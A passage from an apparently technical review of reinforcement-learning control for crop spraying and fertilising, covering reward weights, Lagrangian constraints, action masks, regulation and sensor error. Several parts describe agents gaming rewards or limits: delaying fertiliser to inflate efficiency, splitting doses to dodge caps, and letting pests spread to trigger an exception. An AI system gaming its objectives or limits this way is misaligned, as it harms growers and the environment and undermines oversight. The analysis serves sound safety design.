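Other drone controllers do not penalize drift. Alkhodre, Abi Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fuzzy–PPO Control for Precision UAV Spraying*, report 97% spray accuracy in simulation for a controller that combines PPO with hand-written rules. The simulated air was nearly calm, and they calculated accuracy from the drone's height error alone, so a drone that held its height perfectly would score 100% even if a crosswind carried the spray away.

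### What fertiliser agents did when the price changed

Fertiliser and irrigation researchers have varied the weights more systematically. Their results only partly apply to spraying, because a pest can spread, while a crop responds gradually to nitrogen. But in all these tasks the agent must weigh an immediate penalty against the yield at harvest.

*CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) describes an early example, a simulator in which an agent chooses each week how much nitrogen to put on a field of winter wheat. Its reward is the extra grain compared with an unfertilised crop, minus β times the fertiliser, both in kilograms. At the Dutch prices of the time, a β of about 1 matched the farmer's own costs, and a higher β also put a price on environmental damage.

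Overweg and colleagues used β = 10, so a kilogram of nitrogen was worth applying only if it produced at least 10 kilograms of grain. They do not derive this value from any estimate of damage. With that weight, the PPO agent scored higher than standard Dutch practice in three of four test years, though its yield was somewhat lower in two. The comparison put standard practice at a disadvantage, because it was not designed for fertiliser that costs ten times as much.

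In *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained agents on five sets of weights to control nitrogen and irrigation for simulated maize, then compared what the agents did. These are the Florida results. Leaching means nitrate that washes down through the soil.

| Reward used in training | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) |
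|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (local growing guide) | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Profit, free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 |
| Profit, free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| Profit, nitrogen at double price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Yield, inputs and leaching | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 |

When water was free, the agent used six times as much of it to grow 3.6% more maize. At the normal price, that water would have cost about $670 a hectare, and the extra maize was worth about $60.

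When nitrogen was free, the agent applied almost 20 tonnes a hectare, a hundred times the profit-maximising amount, and harvested practically the same crop. It could apply at most 160 kilograms a day, so it must have fertilised on at least 125 days. The extra nitrogen did not lower its reward, so training gave it no reason to use less. An unpriced pesticide could be overused in the same way, as the free sprays were in the simulated apple orchard.

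The agent penalised for leaching caused slightly more of it than the agent trained to maximise profit, and also scored slightly lower on the leaching reward. Chance in training may explain this, since Tao and colleagues evaluated only one trained policy for each reward. The weights may also have contributed. Relative to the value of maize, the leaching reward penalised water use 28% less than the profit reward did, and irrigation can carry nitrate down through the soil. Changing other weights while adding a penalty can partly cancel the penalty's effect.

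A correct price can also fail if the agent cannot observe enough. When Tao and colleagues hid quantities a farmer could not easily measure, every agent they trained on the profit reward learned to apply no fertiliser and no water. They avoided this with *imitation learning*, in which a second program learns to copy the decisions of an agent that could observe everything. In Florida, these programs earned almost the same profit as the agents they copied, and in Spain they earned slightly more.

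### WOFOSTGym: large penalties for breaking a limit

A designer can also set a very large penalty for crossing a limit, hoping that the agent will never cross it. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) tested this in *WOFOSTGym*, a simulator that covers 23 annual and two perennial crops. Their agents chose among 16 actions, each a set amount of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water.

The main test limited each season to 80 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare and 40 centimetres of water. The agent earned reward for yield and received a large penalty for exceeding either limit. Solow and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms: PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep Q-networks (DQN). For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that applied nitrogen and water until it reached the limits.

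The rule never broke a limit, but it earned a lower average reward than the trained agents. The paper plots the rewards for this test but doesn't report the number of violations. A reward below zero means the agent broke a limit, so agents that averaged more than the rule can't have broken the limits often by the end of training.

Solow and colleagues conclude that "this simple approach to handling constraints is insufficient". This comes right after they describe the rule, so "approach" may mean the rule rather than the penalty. They also write that standard algorithms "struggle with hard constraints", which their next experiment supports more directly.

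In that experiment, a PPO agent grew potatoes and received a penalty of 10,000 whenever nutrients ran off the field. Runoff happens when rain or irrigation reaches fertiliser that has built up on the soil surface. Solow and colleagues trained the agent in four versions of the simulator, where it could see both rainfall and surface fertiliser, only rainfall, only surface fertiliser, or neither. They then counted the days with runoff over 15 seasons.

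Agents that observed both quantities complied better but still caused some runoff, possibly because they observed today's rain but not tomorrow's, so any fertiliser on the surface could still run off. This suggests that even a heavy penalty will not stop a spraying agent from causing drift if a gust can arrive after the nozzle opens.

Penalties worked better on barley, where the limits were stricter at 20 kilograms of fertiliser and 20 centimetres of water. A PPO agent went 15 seasons without violating them. An agent can know exactly how much it has already applied, but it can't know runoff exactly.

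Solow and colleagues then trained three imitators on 100 seasons of the barley agent's decisions.

| Agent | Yield (kg/ha) | Days over the limit, per season |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained with the penalty | 4,376 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4,598 | 0.33 |
| GAIL | 2,647 | 0.67 |
| AIRL | 2,975 | 4.53 |

Behaviour cloning, which copies actions directly, is also the method that Tao and colleagues propose for real farms. It came closest to the original here but still broke a limit about once every three seasons. The copy was trained without the penalty, so its training treated those few decisions as no worse than any other mistake.

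### Harm that a weight does not control

A penalty covers only the harm included in the estimate. Suppose the 9 units of harm in the running example are 3 from drift, which the machine can estimate, and 6 from groundwater pollution, which it can't. Penalizing drift alone at w = 1 gives a break-even probability of 8%. The designer could restore it to 20% by tripling the weight, which works as long as drift and pollution rise and fall together.

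The agent may find a way to reduce the drift it is penalized for by causing more pollution that nobody measures. Suppose that spraying in still air just before rain cuts drift by 1 and raises pollution by 2. If the penalty weight on drift is w = 3, the agent gains 3 from the change, while total harm rises by 1. A higher weight strengthens the incentive to make this trade.

Severe but rare harm can have little influence on the agent's choices even when the estimate includes it. Suppose one flight path always causes harm of 2. A second path causes no harm on 999 flights out of 1,000, but on the remaining flight a gust carries the whole load onto a school, causing harm of 1,000. The average harm on the second path is 1, so an agent that maximises average reward chooses it, although many people would choose the first.

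Training makes this worse. An agent that has flown the second path 500 times in simulation has about a 60% chance of never having met the gust, and until it does, the path looks harmless. (Both flight paths are invented, and the argument follows from how averages work rather than from an experiment.)

A penalty can also fail to deter the agent when breaking the rule gains more reward than the penalty takes away. In the earlier example of ripening fruit, spraying 10 days before harvest earned 29 and left twice the legal residue, while spraying 15 days before earned 19 and stayed within the limit. A penalty of 11 for illegal residue would make the agent spray at 15 days. In a wet year, when fruit rots twice as fast and growers are most tempted to break the law, the two rewards become 59 and 39, so the agent would spray at 10 days and exceed the limit despite the penalty.

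A penalty of 1,000 could make the agent spray too early. Fruit sprayed 15 days before harvest is right at the residue limit, so a small error in the half-life could put it over. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected penalty is 20, which is more than the reward of 19. The agent would instead spray 20 days before harvest, earn 9, and leave the fruit unprotected for the last ten days, when it rots most easily.

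Something like a fee already appears in the drone research. Rodinkov and Savitskiy count their drone's ability to spray in stronger winds as a benefit because it gives operators more days to work. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the trained drone still loses 22% of its spray, nearly twice what the untrained drone loses at 2 metres per second. A grower who used to wait for a calm day and now sprays in the wind would send more pesticide over the field boundary, even though the trained drone loses less spray than the untrained one at any given wind speed.

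### When a price works better than a limit

A penalty on each litre has one clear advantage over a fixed limit, which is that the agent can spray more in a bad year by accepting a larger total penalty. Suppose the first litre of pesticide on a field is worth 10 to the grower in an ordinary year and 30 in an outbreak year, and each further litre is worth 1 less than the one before. Every litre does harm worth 5. The designer has to write the reward before knowing which kind of year it will be, and can either subtract 5 for each litre or set a limit of 15 litres.

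| | Price of 5 per litre | Limit of 15 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Litres, ordinary year | 5 | 10 |
| Litres, outbreak year | 25 | 15 |
| Net benefit, ordinary year | 12.5 | 0 |
| Net benefit, outbreak year | 312.5 | 262.5 |

The price works better than the limit in both years. Under the limit, the agent uses too much pesticide in the ordinary year, because it has no incentive to use less than 15 litres, and too little in the outbreak year.

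Now suppose that anything over 20 litres runs into a stream and kills the fish, a loss of 200. With the same penalty, the agent still applies 25 litres in an outbreak year, and the net benefit drops to 112.5, while the net benefit under the limit stays at 262.5.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general rule in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). As *Rationed price controls and “prices versus quantities”* (2022) summarises the set-up, a regulator with incomplete information chooses between a price and a quantity, while the producers know everything. In the terms of this example, the average advantage of the price over a fixed quantity is

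σ² × (b − h) / (2b²)

Here σ² is the variance in how much the first litre is worth from year to year. The value of each further litre falls by b, and the harm it does rises by h. The price wins when b is larger than h, which means that extra litres lose their value faster than they become more harmful. When harm climbs steeply, as it does at the stream, the fixed quantity wins. (A limit does slightly better than the formula implies, because the agent is free to use less.)

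Work on fisheries supports the same conclusion. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report Weitzman's later finding, from 2002, that a tax on catches is better than tradable quotas when nobody knows how many young fish will join the stock. Pest numbers are at least as hard to predict, but the comparison is loose because fishery managers, unlike farmers controlling pests, want the population to survive.

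The case for prices is weaker when the producer is a spraying agent, for two reasons. Weitzman assumes that producers know their own situation, but an agent may misread its camera images and treat an ordinary year as an outbreak. It would then apply 25 litres where 5 were enough, whereas a limit would have stopped it at 15. The penalty is also based on *estimated* harm, so the agent can reduce it by exploiting errors in the estimate.

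However, software can apply more complicated penalties than most tax offices can. If the designer knew about the stream, the reward could include a penalty of 200 for passing 20 litres. The agent would then stop at 20 litres in an outbreak year, for a net benefit of 300, which is more than either the simple penalty or the limit achieves. Penalties therefore seem best suited to harms that grow steadily and that the machine can estimate well, such as ordinary drift onto bare ground, and least suited to harms that jump sharply at an unknown threshold.

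### Showing the trade-off before choosing a weight

*Multi-objective* training keeps the agent's goals separate and produces a set of policies that make different trade-offs between them, so a designer does not have to choose one weight in advance. The simplest method is to train one agent at each of several weights and show people what each one does.

The earlier field of 100 squares, 25 of them infested, has a camera that misreads 15% of squares. Three policies are worth comparing there.

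| Policy | Chemical and lost crop | Outside harm | Weights that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray everything | 100 | 900 | below 0.2 |
| Spray where the camera sees a pest | 220 | 292.5 | 0.2 to 3.5 |
| Never spray | 1,250 | 0 | above 3.5 |

Every weight from 0.2 to 3.5 leads to the same behaviour, so in this field a designer could overestimate or underestimate the harm by a factor of three without changing what the agent does. The table also lets people debate concrete trade-offs. Following the camera instead of spraying everything prevents 607.5 units of harm at a cost of 120, or about 0.2 per unit. Giving up spraying altogether prevents the remaining 292.5 units at a cost of 1,030, or about 3.5 per unit. Most people could reject the second trade-off without agreeing on an exact value for w.

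The closest thing to this in the farming research is a table in which Tao and colleagues score each of their policies on all five rewards. It shows that some apparent trade-offs barely exist. In Florida, the agent that maximised profit used less nitrogen and less water than the growing guide, lost 83% less nitrate and still had a slightly larger harvest. There was little left for a leaching penalty to improve, and a designer who had seen those results first might not have added one. (Each Florida policy ran on a single year's weather, so a wetter year could look different.)

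Training at several weights can miss some compromises. Suppose a fourth policy cost 900 in chemical and lost crop and caused harm of 150. No other policy in the table beats it on both counts, but training would not select it at any weight, because at every w either the camera policy or never spraying earns a higher reward. Methods that search for such policies directly can find them, but they need more training.

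Who chooses also matters, because the grower pays the costs in the first column of figures, while other people bear most of the harm in the second. A grower who chose alone, based only on cost, would spray everything, as the agent does at w = 0.

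## Constraints that limit what the agent may do

A designer can also set a limit directly, such as two sprays per field, without deciding how heavily to penalize a third. The agent then earns as much reward as it can within the limit.

The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. To the usual states, actions and rewards it adds a *cost*, which counts whatever the designer wants to limit. The task is to

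maximise the average return, subject to average total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. If each spray has a cost of 1 and d = 2, the agent may spray twice on average.

Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, divide the constraints in farm management into limits on a running total, such as the fertiliser used in a season, and limits that apply at every moment, such as a minimum temperature. A sprayer needs both, because a cap on herbicide covers a whole season but a wind limit applies whenever the nozzle is open.

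### How training finds the price of a limit

The most common way to train such an agent is the *Lagrangian method*. It subtracts a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, much like an ordinary penalty term, but training adjusts λ, the *multiplier*, until the agent keeps to the limit:

1. Train the agent for a while with the current λ.
2. Measure its average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, or lower it if the cost is below.
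4. Repeat.

The update in step 3 is

λ ← λ + α × (average cost − d)

where α sets the size of the adjustment and λ never falls below zero.

In the running example, the crop on a square is worth V = 50 and a treatment costs c = 1. Spraying a square with infestation probability p therefore gains 50p − 1 on average. Suppose a field has five doubtful squares and the agent may spray at most twice.

| Infestation probability | Gain from spraying | Gain at λ = 12 | Gain at λ = 16 |
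|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 32 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 29 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.15 | 6.5 | −5.5 | −9.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | −10.5 | −14.5 |

With λ = 0, the agent sprays all five squares, three more than the cap allows. If α = 4, λ rises to 12. The agent then sprays three squares, one too many, so λ rises to 16. Now it sprays two, so λ stops changing. Any λ between 14 and 29 would give the same result.

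A cap sets the same limit on spraying even when prices change. If the crop doubled in value, the five gains would become 89, 59, 29, 14 and 4. An agent with a fixed penalty of 16 would then spray three squares, whereas retraining with the cap would raise λ above 29 and keep the agent to two squares.

But the designer still has to choose the right cap. If each treatment does harm worth 9 outside the field, as in earlier sections, the first three squares are worth spraying and the other two are not. A cap of two therefore leaves one of those three unsprayed, and a cap of four would let the agent spray a square that is not worth spraying.

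Training can also fail to settle. With α = 30, λ jumps from 0 to 90 and the agent stops spraying. λ then falls to 30, where the agent sprays one square, and back to 0, where it sprays all five. This cycle repeats forever. The agent sprays two squares on average, so its average in the training record would meet the limit exactly, even though no policy in the cycle sprays two squares.

Such oscillation is a known weakness of the Lagrangian method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces it by adjusting the multiplier with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. All its tests were in simulation.

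### Limits on fertiliser for simulated wheat

Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) tried the Lagrangian method on fertiliser management rather than pesticide spraying, and only in simulation (*Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*).

Each week, the agent chose how much nitrogen to give a field of Dutch winter wheat, from 0 to 80 kilograms per hectare. A Lagrangian version of PPO trained it to keep to two limits: at most four applications a season, and none before the crop emerged or after it began to flower. (Another passage in the paper puts the maximum at three.)

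The limits were partly a response to reward hacking. The team wanted a high *nitrogen use efficiency*, which is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen that came from fertiliser, seed and the air. In early experiments, agents withheld fertiliser until just before harvest, which Baja and colleagues call unrealistic and potentially harmful. They don't explain in detail why this increased the reward, but a late application would make the season's nitrogen budget look balanced even though the crop had little time to use it.

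The final reward had target ranges of 0.5 to 0.9 for efficiency and 0 to 40 kilograms per hectare for nitrogen *surplus* (the nitrogen supplied minus the nitrogen in the grain). Efficiency above 0.9 or a surplus below zero suggests that the crop is depleting the soil. Extra yield earned reward only when both measures were within range.

The team also trained agents with three rival rewards:

- **Relative yield:** the original CropGym reward, again with β = 10.
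- **Yield and nitrogen loss:** 0.2 per kilogram of yield, minus 1 per kilogram of fertiliser and 5 per kilogram of leached nitrogen.
- **Profit:** income from grain minus the cost of fertiliser, at 2020 prices. A kilogram of fertiliser paid for itself if it produced about 1.1 kilograms of grain.

None of these rewards included the target ranges, so the team added the ranges as constraints. The table gives medians per hectare over 39 years of historical weather. "Standard practice" is a fixed schedule, and "Demeter" is an optimiser that knows the season's weather in advance.

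| Policy | Yield (t) | Fertiliser (kg) | Surplus (kg) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency reward | 9.43 | 190 | 27.2 | 0.87 |
| Relative yield | 9.61 | 210 | 50.2 | 0.79 |
| Yield and nitrogen loss | 9.05 | 140 | −11.1 | 1.07 |
| Profit | 9.93 | 290 | 120.4 | 0.61 |
| Standard practice | 9.61 | 220 | 52.6 | 0.78 |
| Demeter | 9.73 | 202 | 39.9 | 0.83 |

The agent with the efficiency reward cut the nitrogen surplus to about half that of standard practice and lost less than 2% of the yield. However, in 10 of the 39 years its efficiency was high enough to risk depleting the soil, which never happened under standard practice. The agent that minimised nitrogen loss typically took more nitrogen out of the field than went in.

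The profit agent had a median surplus of 120, three times its limit. Baja and colleagues attribute this to the *constraint critic*, the part of the program that predicts future violations, which could not predict efficiency or surplus accurately. An error in the formulas for the efficiency and surplus constraints may also have contributed. As printed, they penalize the agent when it is *inside* the target range. This is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in the code would have stopped the constraints from working.

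The limits on number and timing worked better, though apparently not for every agent. In 2020, the one season the paper plots, the efficiency and relative-yield agents stayed within both. The profit agent must have fertilised more than four times in some seasons, because the confidence interval for its median reaches 350 kilograms and four applications of 80 kilograms add up to only 320.

For a sprayer, a cap on the number of treatments should likewise be easier to learn than a limit on residue or drift, which the agent cannot fully observe. Fertiliser is a weaker guide to the effects of a missed pesticide application, because an untreated pest can spread.

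### Guards at the moment of spraying

Lagrangian training changes what an agent tends to do, but it does not block forbidden sprays. Even the heavily penalised agents in WOFOSTGym sometimes caused runoff. A designer can add a guard that checks each action before the machine carries it out.

An *action mask* removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. In HAM-PPO, the policy gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as −10,000,000,000, which reduces its probability to practically zero. In an example from Khosravi and colleagues, five actions each have a 20% chance, and after the mask removes one, the other four each have a 25% chance. The learning update also leaves the forbidden action's score unchanged.

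HAM-PPO uses masks written by hand, mostly to keep the robot in its crop row and inside the field. The published algorithm doesn't mask the choice between spraying and holding off, so the robot may spray a healthy square or treat the same square twice. A designer could use the same mechanism to remove the "spray" action when the wind is too strong or harvest is too near.

Baja and colleagues argue that hard-coded limits can reduce exploration and stop an agent from learning why an action is bad. This matters less for a legal limit, which the agent must obey even if breaking it would be profitable. Applying the mask during training as well as in the field is still better, because an agent trained without a wind limit may postpone a treatment until an afternoon when the mask forbids it.

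*Projection* replaces a forbidden request with the nearest permitted one, and it suits settings that vary continuously, such as dose or flow. If the maximum is 1 litre per hectare and the agent requests 1.3, the machine applies 1. The nearest permitted action isn't always sensible. If a product may be applied at 0.8 to 1 litre per hectare or not at all, a request for 0.3 becomes zero and a request for 0.5 becomes 0.8, so a small change in the agent's estimate can switch the result between no treatment and a full one.

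Masks and projection are software, and they fail if the program crashes or a valve sticks open. An *interlock* is a separate device that cuts the flow when a condition isn't met, whatever the agent commands. To protect against a stuck valve, it needs its own shut-off valve further up the line. It should also close that valve when its wind gauge stops working. That prevents illegal spraying but can leave part of the field untreated, so the machine should record every square it misses.

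### On average or every time

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected value, limits on a probability and limits that apply in every state. The difference matters for pesticide residue in food. Suppose a farm sends out ten batches of fruit, nine with 0.3 milligrams of residue per kilogram and one with 2. The average is 0.47, just under a legal limit of 0.5, but one batch has four times the permitted residue. A limit on the average would allow this, but a limit on every batch would not, nor would a rule that at most 5% of batches may exceed 0.5.

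The Lagrangian method normally controls the average number of sprays. Suppose all five squares in the earlier field have an infestation probability of 0.9, so that spraying any of them gains 44. The agent sprays all five if λ is below 44 and none if λ is above 44. It can average two sprays only by choosing at random, for example by spraying each square with 40% probability. With that policy, it would spray three or more squares about 32% of the time.

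Baja's team set the limit on violations at zero. Since violations can't be negative, their average is zero only if there are none, so in theory a limit on the average becomes a limit on every season. But with a limit of zero, every accidental violation during training permanently raises the multiplier, which could make an agent too cautious.

Another approach is to learn a different multiplier for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this tends to make the oscillation worse. To counter this, it adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted.

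Some limits must also hold at every point in a field. In *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated aircraft to cross a field quickly while giving every point at least a minimum dose of pesticide. Plants near three centres needed the most. A conventional method that checked a fixed grid left some places underdosed, even with 10,000 grid points. The team's method repeatedly searched for a place with too little pesticide, added a constraint for it and dropped constraints that no longer mattered, and it needed only about five constraints at a time.

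Zhang and colleagues attribute the conventional method's failures to the gaps between grid points, but the two methods also used different training algorithms, so the gaps may be only part of the reason. Their own method has a tolerance of 0.1, or nearly 4% of the dose required at the centres, so the constraint holds at "every point" only to within that margin.

The task sets a minimum dose but no maximum, so an aircraft could drench the whole field and still satisfy every constraint. Only the reward for reaching the far side quickly discourages it from lingering.

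### Turning the law into machine rules

Pesticide labels in the United States are legally enforceable. Every label states that using the product "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling" violates federal law, according to EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels*. The worker-protection rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Violations of this part* apply this prohibition to "any person" and count arranging for an application as use. A grower who sends out a robot is therefore probably still responsible for what it sprays.

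The printed label may not contain all the rules. In an approval letter for a herbicide, EPA (2026) warns the manufacturer that a website mentioned on the label legally becomes part of the labelling. The rules also depend on the type of machine. No-Till Farmer's *Drone applied crop protection may face new labeling requirements* reports that a drone may currently apply any product with a label for aerial use, subject to state rules and licences. EPA plans to assess the risks of drones separately in future.

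In the European Union, Regulation 1107/2009 also requires users to follow the conditions on the label. A directive adopted the same year required member states to protect water with no-spray buffer zones. It also banned aerial spraying, with exceptions.

A machine can enforce many of these rules, but each needs a precise definition.

| Legal rule | What the machine can check | What can go wrong |
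|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | Dose already on the square plus the planned dose | Overlapping passes count separately |
| Maximum number of treatments | A log for each square and active ingredient | Another sprayer's treatments are missing |
| Pre-harvest interval | Days until the earliest possible harvest | The grower harvests early |
| Buffer zone | Distance to water, minus the position error | The map omits a ditch |
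| Wind limit | Gusts at the height of the nozzle | The gauge is sheltered |

The details of a constraint can change its effect. If a buffer zone is 10 metres wide and the machine's position may be wrong by 2 metres, the machine has to stop 12 metres from the water. If the wind limit is 5 metres per second and the machine checks a ten-minute average, it could keep spraying through a gust of 7 metres per second.

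A mask is most useful where the agent would otherwise accept a penalty and take the prohibited action anyway. In the earlier example of ripening fruit, a mask that enforced a 15-day interval would stop the agent from spraying late in a wet year. But the agent would then spray exactly 15 days before harvest, the most profitable day still allowed, and the fruit could still exceed the residue limit if the chemical broke down slowly.

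### What the EU will require of autonomous sprayers

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*. It governs the design of machines rather than the choice of product or dose. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026) has several requirements that affect a learning sprayer:

- The operator must be able to stop the application immediately, and the machine must not lose pesticide while stopped.
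- The manufacturer must assess the risk of accidental pollution, design the machine to prevent drift, and test how accurately it applies and distributes the spray.
- A control system that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and area, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazardous situation.
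- An autonomous machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risks require it.
- Where remote supervision is relevant, the machine must not run unless the supervision is active.

These requirements would rule out an agent that could rewrite its own safety limits, but they would not correct a bad reward. A sprayer could meet every requirement and still treat a field that has no pests, as long as it put the spray where it was told to. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so the rule on self-changing settings protects bystanders more clearly than it protects streams, which are protected mainly by the requirements about drift and pollution.

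The EU amended its AI rules in July 2026, exempting machinery from direct application of the AI Act, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

### How an agent can obey a limit and still spray badly

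Suppose an outbreak raises the infestation probability to 0.9 on all five squares, and a guard enforces the cap of two sprays. Three squares go untreated, each with an expected crop loss of 45. Treating each one would have been worth 35, even after subtracting 9 for outside harm, so the cap causes a net loss of 105. The loss could be larger because the pest may spread from the untreated squares.

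A generous cap can let the agent spray too much. With a cap of four, the agent in the ordinary field sprays the square with a 15% chance of infestation for a gain of 6.5, although the treatment does harm worth 9. Baja's Demeter optimiser also used almost all of its allowance, with a median surplus of 39.9 against a limit of 40 in all five soil conditions tested. Demeter could work so close to the limit because it knew the weather in advance. An agent without that knowledge would often exceed 40 if it aimed for 39.9. A designer can reduce both problems by setting the internal limit below the legal one and keeping a penalty for each treatment, even those within the cap.

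An agent can also split or combine applications to get around a badly defined limit. If the rule is 1 litre per treatment, it can apply 0.9 litres on Monday and again on Tuesday. If the rule is two treatments a season, it can double the dose. It might also switch to another brand with the same active ingredient, or spray just before and just after the date when the count resets. These examples come from reading the rules, and nobody has reported a spraying agent doing this. The log should therefore add up the active ingredient on each square over a moving period, such as the past 12 months, regardless of which product contained it or which machine applied it.

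A strict limit on a poor proxy can fail to reduce the harm. Baja's team tested the efficiency agent on soil that began the season with either 5 or 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. The surplus was almost the same, at 32 and 29 kilograms, but the nitrogen lost from the field was 12 kilograms in one case and 73 in the other. Both cases would have met a surplus limit of 40 kilograms. A cap on kilograms of pesticide has the same weakness if the agent can switch products.

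### Who may lift a limit

The outbreak example suggests that some limits need exceptions, but an agent that can trigger an exception itself has an incentive to create an emergency. Suppose the cap rises from two sprays to five when at least three squares have an infestation probability above 0.8. In the ordinary field, only one square does. If the agent sprays two squares now, it spends 2 on pesticide and expects to lose crop worth 25 on the other three, for a total loss of 27. If it waits until the pest has spread to all five squares, it may treat them all for 5. Waiting earns more if the delay causes less than 22 in permanent damage.

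A person should therefore make the decision, using evidence from squares that the agent did not choose to inspect. Who that person is depends on where the limit came from. A grower who set a cap to save money can raise it, but neither the grower nor the manufacturer can waive a limit on the label.

US federal law allows emergency and special local registrations, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Pesticides*. The EPA decides on emergency exemptions, usually after a state agency applies. In the EU, Article 53 of Regulation 1107/2009 allows a member state to authorise a product for up to 120 days if no other reasonable means can contain the danger.

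The machine should receive any exception that allows a higher dose as a temporary rule that names the product, crop, area, maximum dose and end date. The old limit should return automatically when the rule expires. Under the Machinery Regulation, a remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may only stop it, start it or move it to safety. The supervisor therefore could not approve a higher dose limit remotely, and the new limit would have to reach the machine by some other route.

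The pest keeps spreading while the grower waits for official approval. The agent can report which squares it would have treated without the cap and how much each treatment would have gained. In the outbreak, the report would list three squares with gains of 44 each, compared with 14, 6.5 and 1.5 in an ordinary year. The grower could then inspect those squares and apply for an exception early.

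## Sensor error, model error and testing in the field

An agent's list of squares to treat helps a grower only if the infestation probabilities on it are accurate. In a real field, those probabilities come from a camera that misreads some plants and a pest model that is at best roughly correct. An agent with a sound reward and sensible limits can therefore still spray the wrong squares.

### When most alarms are false

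In a hypothetical field of 2,000 squares, 5% are infested. The camera misclassifies 15% of both healthy and infested squares, the same error rate as the camera-triggered sprayer in the HAM-PPO simulation.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infested | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Healthy | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 370 | 1,630 | 2,000 |

Of the 370 alarms, 285 (77%) are false. The camera reads 85% of squares correctly, but healthy squares outnumber infested ones 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. The same camera would raise 300 alarms in a field with no pest, so the number of alarms is a poor sign of an outbreak.

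A machine that sprays on every alarm treats 18.5% of the field, nearly four times the infested area, and still leaves 15 infested squares untreated. In the running example, the crop on a square is worth 50, and each treatment costs 1 and does harm worth 9 outside the field. If an untreated infestation destroys the whole crop on a square, the 85 correct treatments save 4,250. The costs and outside harm of all 370 treatments total 3,700, which leaves a net gain of 550. If an infestation destroys only 30% of the crop, the correct treatments save 1,275, and the result is a net loss of 2,425. An agent whose reward omits the outside harm would spray on every alarm in both cases, because a square that triggers an alarm has a 23% chance of being infested, and under that reward spraying breaks even at 2% in the first case and 7% in the second.

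Training only on fields more heavily infested than the one being sprayed makes this worse. Where 25% of squares are infested, the same camera's alarms are right 65% of the time. An agent trained only on such fields would treat alarms as equally reliable in a field where only 23% of them are right. For a pest that destroys 40% of the crop, spraying breaks even, counting outside harm, when the probability of infestation is 50%. The agent would therefore spray after every alarm in the second field, even though the probability of infestation is too low to justify it.

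If the machine inspects each flagged square again and sprays only those flagged twice, it treats about 115 squares instead of 370, and 63% of those 115 are infested. However, it misses about 28 infested squares instead of 15. These figures assume that the errors in the two readings are independent, but mud on a leaf would probably cause the same camera to make the same mistake twice.

A classifier with high overall accuracy can also miss one pest almost every time. *AI driven multi modal deep learning system for wheat disease detection* (Priyadarshi and Khekare, 2026) describes a system that passes camera readings to a simulated agent, which decides when to recommend pesticide. One of its disease classifiers was right on 91% of images. But only 234 training images, less than 2% of the total, showed stem fly, an insect pest. If the test images had the same mix, a classifier that missed every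 stem fly could still score 98%. Buyers and testers of such a system should ask for the miss rate for each pest.

### Training for an uncertain pest

The agent's model of the pest can be wrong even when the camera data is accurate. For example, aphids might double every week in the simulator but every four days in the actual field. *Robust training* prepares the policy for such errors by training it on many plausible models instead of one, with extra weight on those where it does badly.

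Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simplified pest-control problem. The state was one of 51 pest levels, as measured by trapping, and the five actions were increasingly potent pesticides. The reward was the value of the yield minus the cost of pesticide. The program had only 300 logged steps from a single run to learn from. The team used them to draw 100 plausible models of how the pest responds, then looked for the policy with the highest

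score = (1 − λ) × average return + λ × average return in the worst models

The team set λ to 0.5 and counted the worst 30% of models as the bad cases. With λ = 0, the score does not include risk, and with λ = 1, it depends only on the bad cases. They called the mixture *soft-robust*.

A policy optimized for the average model had the highest average profit, but also a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. An older, more cautious method reduced the risk but lowered the average profit, and it still did not account for the most extreme losses. The soft-robust policies balanced average profit and risk better. However, the team scored the policies on the same 100 models it had used to compute them. Those models assumed exponential growth, while the simulated pest's growth levelled off as its numbers rose. The comparison therefore shows how the policies handle uncertainty within the fitted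 models, but not how they would perform if all of those models were wrong.

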